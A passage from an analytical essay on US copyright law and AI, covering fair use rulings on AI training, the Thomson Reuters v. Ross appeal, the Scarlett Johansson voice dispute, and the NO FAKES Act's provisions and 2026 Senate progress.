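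The judges differed most over market dilution, the theory that AI can harm a work's market by producing masses of competing works, even when none copies it. The Copyright Office had given the example that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. Alsup dismissed such concerns as no different from a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create competition for authors. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because one person with a model can produce far more than one trained writer. He believed that dilution could defeat fair use in many cases, but the authors before him had hardly tried to prove it.

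Garcia and Rose's filing gives some support to both judges. They wrote in the fair use section that models do not replace the works they train on, but warned in the authorship section that AI lets large entertainment companies "flood an already-crowded market with low-cost alternatives". The two statements are compatible only if copyright law should ignore that kind of harm. There is a good argument that it should, since copyright protects particular expression and leaves style and genre free for everyone. But the fourth fair use factor is the effect on the market for a work, and it is not limited to the effect of copies, so Chhabria's reading has a basis in the statute. If plaintiffs produce good sales data showing this harm, Rose's side will have to rely entirely on the argument that the law should ignore it.

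Claims of harm from lost license fees are more circular. A publisher says it was harmed because an AI company didn't pay for permission, but the court still has to decide whether the company needed permission. Pamela Samuelson, a copyright scholar at Berkeley, told the Colorado conference that courts have generally rejected such claims, and both Alsup and Chhabria did. Still, the circularity objection gets harder to sustain as more AI companies buy licenses. Bruni warns against both inventing speculative markets this way and dismissing real ones too readily.

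The Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* ruling bears on whose use a court should judge. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation later licensed the portrait to a magazine. The Court judged that specific license. Because both pictures could illustrate a magazine story about Prince, they shared a purpose, which counted against fair use. On this approach, a developer's training could be fair even if a customer's use of the model is not, for instance when the customer generates a near-copy of a stock photograph to avoid paying for it. This is consistent with the three-stage analysis of 2023. The Copyright Office was less willing to separate the stages, and reasoned that how a company deploys a model helps determine the purpose of training it.

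### The first appeal

The Delaware case reached an appeals court first. Ross Intelligence had built a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. To train it, Ross used material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors add to court opinions. The ABA Journal reported that the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and that this was not fair use. Yet Ross's tool returned passages from judges' opinions, which nobody owns, and never showed users a headnote.

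In that respect Ross looks much like Accolade, which copied a rival's work to build a product that didn't contain it. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters countered that Ross already had a collection of opinions and could have built its product from them without copying Westlaw. It also claimed harm to an emerging market for training licenses.

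The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* noted that this was the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use. Mills reads it to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. That reading is probably too broad, because the judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case". Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that they also stressed the case did not involve generative AI.

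Both camps nonetheless expect the ruling to matter. Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, states the Copyright Alliance's view in its title. Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, thinks the court should have been more skeptical that headnotes deserve copyright. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection would not help a company that trained on novels.

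Bruni counted nearly one hundred active copyright suits against generative AI companies as of spring 2026. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 5, US courts had still not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work.

At the Colorado conference in November 2025, Rose predicted that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide the fair use question, but not for at least a decade. Rose doubted that the question would still matter by then, because Rose expected developers to soon stop training new base models on enormous datasets. Even if they do, the lawsuits are about copying that has already taken place. Blake Reid, who hosted the conference, put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

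Rose was more persuasive in identifying retrieval-augmented generation as the next dispute. In this method, a system looks up documents when a user asks a question and bases its answer on them. This can be worse for a newspaper than training, since people may read a summary of today's article instead of visiting the newspaper's website. Much of the 2023 argument also doesn't apply, because a retrieval system fetches the article itself whether or not the model retains its training data.

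The politics had also changed since Rose came to copyright, when fair use was a defense for individuals against record labels and film studios. Now many people saw copyright as their only protection against technology companies. News publishers told Rose that they would use it whatever the collateral damage, because they might not survive otherwise. Rose agreed with AI companies on much of the law but called them "our worst enemies in terms of just being a palatable messenger". After years of opposing publishers' demands for payment for links, Rose was having long conversations with them about how to support local journalism without destroying fair use.

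Macpherson and Tumadóttir took up the same problem in October 2026. They describe AI companies locking up information through exclusive deals, and publishers responding with blocks, licenses and lawsuits. Together, these practices could close off the open web to researchers, archives and everyone else. Macpherson and Tumadóttir propose principles for preventing this, and want policymakers to require changes from AI developers and rightsholders where incentives fail. Rose did not co-write their article, which takes a firmer position than the voluntary approach to opt-outs that Rose and Garcia took in 2023.

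## Digital replicas and the NO FAKES Act

In 2023, the Copyright Office also asked about likeness, which copyright barely protects. In a filing that otherwise warned against new rights, Garcia and Rose wrote that they "broadly support" an individual right against digital replication by generative AI. State right-of-publicity laws are uneven and generally help only the few people whose likeness has commercial value.

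Garcia and Rose had reservations about how Congress might draft such a right, including whether people could transfer it, how long it would last, and when platforms would be liable for their users' uploads. They also raised the "digital doppelganger" problem, in which a face generated by a model happens to resemble a real but unknown person. They thought that person should have no claim, and that the resemblance should not trigger an inquiry into the model's training data.

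They opposed any protection for artistic style. They argued that artists have always imitated one another, that passing off an imitation as the original artist's work is already illegal, and that a right over style would be too broad for courts to administer. The argument is legally sound, since a style has no clear boundaries, but it does little to help an illustrator whose clients can now get the same look from a model for almost nothing.

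### The voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's

In May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that Sky, one of OpenAI's chatbot voices, sounded a lot like her. Johansson had voiced an AI assistant in Spike Jonze's film *Her*. OpenAI had made Sky from another person's recordings, according to Scientific American's *Who Owns Your Voice in the Age of AI?*, but it suspended the voice out of respect for Johansson's concerns.

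In an article for Public Knowledge, Rose explained why Johansson might still lose in court. Some states have expansive publicity rights, which can cover soundalikes, while others offer limited protection or none. Even in a favorable state, the voice has to be identifiable as Johansson's. Rose thought Johansson's voice was less closely tied to her identity than her face was, and that a jury would have to decide whether an average person would recognize it.

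Rose also argued that OpenAI was trying to evoke Samantha, the character Johansson voiced in *Her*, rather than Johansson herself. By her analogy, a police robot that spoke like Kevin Conroy, who voiced Batman, would make people think of Batman. On that reasoning, OpenAI's Sky voice might be an unauthorized derivative of *Her*, or "a (potentially very expensive) Spike Jonze fanfic," as Rose put it, and the relevant claim might be copyright infringement.

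The copyright theory would not help Johansson, because the claim would belong to whoever owns the film. Courts have also been less strict than Rose about separating performers from their roles. In 1992 the game-show host Vanna White won a case against Samsung over a commercial with a robot dressed as her, and the robot was recognizable largely because of the game board beside it. Rose mentioned the case to *Nature*, saying that a person had already "won against a literal robot", and predicted that AI cases would become "increasingly bananas".

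In the same interview, which Scientific American republished, Rose was more worried about people who are not famous. Rose said publicity rights make sense for Johansson but not for a 16-year-old girl whose likeness someone has put into sexual imagery. Giving everyone a celebrity's right could backfire, because a novelty photo app could put an unrestricted, irrevocable license to the user's likeness in its terms of service. Most people would never read such a clause, though Johansson has lawyers who could strike it out.

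### How the NO FAKES Act would work

Senators released the NO FAKES Act as a discussion draft in October 2023 and introduced revised bills in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* explains that every version has aimed to create a federal property right in a person's own voice and visual likeness, which the person can license and enforce against unauthorized replicas.

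The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person. A cartoon or a song in a singer's general style would not count. The bill gives everyone, famous or not, a right over digital replicas of themselves. In the version senators introduced in May 2026, a living person can license this right but not assign it outright. A license can last up to ten years and must be written, signed and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A minor's license can last up to five years, needs court approval and ends when the minor turns 18. These limits do not apply to licenses under a union contract that addresses digital replicas.

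After a person's death, the right passes to the heirs for ten years. They can then renew it for five years at a time if they show they have been using the likeness publicly, up to 70 years after the death.

Anyone who knowingly distributes an unauthorized replica can be liable, as can anyone who offers a product designed mainly to make unauthorized replicas of specific people. Makers of general-purpose AI tools are not liable unless they market the tools for that use. Exceptions cover news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, but none applies to sexually explicit replicas.

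Platforms that host user uploads get a safe harbor much like the one in Section 512. They must take down a replica after a valid notice and remove later uploads that match its digital "fingerprint". A platform that has made a good-faith effort to comply owes at least $25,000 for each work containing a replica that it should have removed. Statutory damages can reach $750,000 per work for a platform that has not made such an effort.

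The NO FAKES Act would also let a company, such as a record label, that has an exclusive contract for a recording artist's services sue over a replica of that artist, even though the voice belongs to the artist.

### Rose's objections and the later drafts

In April 2024 the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee held a hearing on the draft NO FAKES Act. In a Public Knowledge statement, Rose complained that the hearing had heard only from the entertainment industry. Rose compared the 4.4 million people who worked in entertainment, arts and recreation in 2022, most of whom never license their voice or likeness, with the more than 329 million other Americans. Rose said that "representatives for less than 1% of the population" were steering the policy.

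The 4.4 million people are about 1.3% of the population, so the figure of less than 1% is right only if at least a quarter of them do not license their likeness. That is very likely, but Rose gave no count of the people who do. The argument holds without one, because on any estimate most people the bill covers will never sell the use of their likeness.

Rose wanted the bill to give those people tools to remove deepfakes, especially intimate ones; safeguards against false takedowns; reasonable terms after death; and automatic return of rights, so that nobody could be "snookered" into signing away a likeness for life. Over the next two years, Congress and the bill's sponsors provided much of what she wanted.

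Congress dealt with intimate images in a separate law, the Take It Down Act of 2025. The law criminalizes publishing such images, real or AI-generated, without the subject's consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. This gave Rose's 16-year-old a remedy that doesn't depend on the value of her likeness. But the law has no counter-notice procedure, so it does much less for someone whose lawful post a platform removes by mistake.

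The term after death also became shorter for most people. The draft before the 2024 hearing gave 70 years of protection. The 2024 bill replaced this with the renewable ten-year term, which the sponsors kept in 2025, as PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025* describes. An estate that keeps licensing a star can still keep the right for 70 years, but an ordinary family's right will lapse after ten. Rose had complained that a label could "trot out a holographic Michael Jackson for another 60 years". Jackson died in 2009, so his first ten years ended in 2019, and under the May 2026 text his estate would apparently get no federal right, though state law could still protect it.

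The ten-year cap on licenses partly achieves the automatic return of rights, because nobody can sign away their likeness for life in one contract. A company can still ask for a new license when the old one expires, and finished works can stay in circulation on the old terms.

The safeguards against false takedowns are harder to judge. The 2025 bill set a minimum penalty of $25,000 for a false or deceptive notice. In the May 2026 text, failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This rule is much stronger than Section 512(f), which Rose had told the Senate was ineffective in practice.

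But a user who wants a post restored faces more obstacles than under the DMCA. Earlier versions of the bill had no formal way to contest a removal. The 2026 version added a counter-notification, which the user must sign by hand in front of a notary. The platform can then decide whether to restore the post, but it must wait at least 14 days to do so. In 2020, Rose had criticized a 14-day wait in a process that didn't require a notary.

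The fingerprint rule, new in 2025, revived another of Rose's concerns from that testimony. In *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, EFF called the rule a mandate for broad filters and pointed to the false matches that copyright filters already make. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 2026 text defines a fingerprint as unique to one piece of material, so that a false match is effectively impossible. Such a filter would catch little besides exact copies of a file. It would miss many altered copies, which is bad for victims, but it would also leave most parodies and news reports alone.

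### The case for the bill

The bill would also protect ordinary people, which gives supporters a good answer to the charge that it is for celebrities. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, cites the case of a Baltimore high school principal. According to police, the school's athletic director used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. The principal's voice had no commercial value, so publicity law in most states would have offered little help, and the Take It Down Act does not cover nonsexual recordings. The principal could sue for defamation, but a recording spreads in hours and a lawsuit takes months or years, so a federal takedown right would be faster.

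The bill would also help performers who are not famous but make a living from their voices, such as voice actors, who may lose work to clones. After the 2023 strike, Hollywood actors won a contract that bars filmmakers from using a digital replica of an actor without explicit consent. That contract binds only the studios that signed it, not other people who make replicas.

SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, gathered more than 16,000 signatures on an open letter supporting the 2026 bill. IPWatchdog's *NO FAKES Reintroduced with More Protections for Libraries and Researchers* (2026) lists Disney, Universal Music Group, Warner Music Group, the Authors Guild, the trade groups for record labels and film studios, and OpenAI among the bill's backers. The bill puts most of the liability on people who distribute replicas and little on companies that make general-purpose models, which helps explain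 why OpenAI supports it even after the Johansson affair.

### Public Knowledge's alternative

Public Knowledge set out its own approach in *Digital Replicas, Part II*, probably in late 2024. It is not clear who wrote these guidelines, so they are better evidence of the group's position than of Rose's. They divide the harm from replicas into commercial (such as cloning a singer), dignitary (such as sexual deepfakes) and democratic (such as faking a president's words), with different remedies for each.

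To address commercial harm, the guidelines call for a federal law that would harmonize the states' publicity rights, but they reject any new intellectual property right. They say Congress should instead build on state laws that do not treat likeness as property, or update federal trademark law. They also say that people should have a lawyer when they license a likeness, and that licenses should be strictly limited in time and use.

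This seems to retreat from the 2023 comments, which supported a new individual right. The two positions can be reconciled, because a right can be personal without being property. People have a right not to be defamed, for example, but they cannot license it to a studio. Garcia and Rose also wrote in 2023 that publicity rights "are not exactly copyrights or intellectual property rights". A personal right of this kind would address Rose's concern about people signing away their likenesses more directly than the ten-year cap does.

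The guidelines' claim that existing law already has a solution for "every existing commercial harm" is less convincing. *AI and Personality Rights*, Public Knowledge's one-page summary for policymakers, says that only certain states recognize these claims and that they don't cover most people's likenesses. An unknown voice actor in a state that doesn't recognize them may therefore have no remedy for a commercial harm.

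The summary also calls for a federal system that overrides state law. The NO FAKES Act would block many future state laws on replicas, but the May 2026 text keeps claims that existed under state law on January 2, 2025. Those should include claims under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects people's voices and likenesses. The uneven state laws that Rose has complained about since 2023 would mostly remain, alongside a new federal right.

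### The 2026 vote

Public Knowledge signed a letter against the 2025 bill (Center for Democracy & Technology, 2025). The signatories predicted that the bill would struggle to survive constitutional review but could do substantial damage in the meantime. In *NO FAKES 2025* (2025), Authors Alliance also objected that the new version addressed none of the main concerns about the first.

The 2026 revision conceded more to the critics, with the counter-notification and an exemption for libraries, archives and educational institutions. In June the group nevertheless joined EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the free-market R Street Institute and others in signing a second letter, which urged the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the bill in its current form.

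In its account of the letter, EFF warns that a platform that misjudges whether something is satire has no protection and faces up to $750,000 per work. EFF is largely right about the lack of protection. The May text reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed an item was not a digital replica, but not for one that mistook a replica for parody. But EFF omits that the $750,000 maximum is for platforms that have not made a good-faith effort to comply. For those that have, the minimum is $25,000, which is still enough to make removal the safer choice when a user's video earns the platform a few cents.

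EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) also overstates the bill's reach by describing a property right in a person's look, voice and "general style". The bill's definition of a digital replica covers only voice and visual likeness.

The committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18. Four senators, including Republicans Ted Cruz and Mike Lee, raised concerns, mostly about free speech, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The committee also adopted an amendment that limits liability when a replica happens to resemble someone who is not famous. Garcia and Rose had described this doppelganger problem to the Copyright Office in 2023, though others may have raised it too.

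Rose still wanted major changes. S&P Global (2026) reported that Public Knowledge did not oppose the bill. That appears to conflict with the letter the group had just signed, unless it objected to this text and not to a federal law in general. Rose told S&P Global to imagine a competitor buying an app like FaceTune, which edits selfies, to acquire its users' likeness rights: "suddenly, Amazon.com Inc. holds the right to make deepfakes of you". Rose added that people could lose their likeness rights in a debt collection or bankruptcy proceeding.

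The FaceTune example is plausible, but under the May text Amazon could use a likeness only in the ways the original license described, and for no more than ten years. The text doesn't stop a company from selling the licenses it holds, and "reasonably specific" could allow a vague description that users accept without reading. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Revised No FAKES Act Still Poses Danger of Our Losing Control* adds that an "authorized representative" can sign without the person's knowledge, a particular danger for young athletes, models and singers who have signed broad management contracts.

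The bankruptcy example is more speculative. A living person cannot assign the right, which should make it hard for creditors to take it outright. But the bill defines the right as property and does not specify whether a court could force a debtor to license it. The sponsors would lose little by adding a sentence to rule that out, since none of their public arguments depends on giving creditors access to people's likenesses.

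On September 30, Blackburn tried to pass the bill on the Senate floor, but Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate can pass a bill quickly if nobody objects, but one senator's objection is enough to prevent this. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
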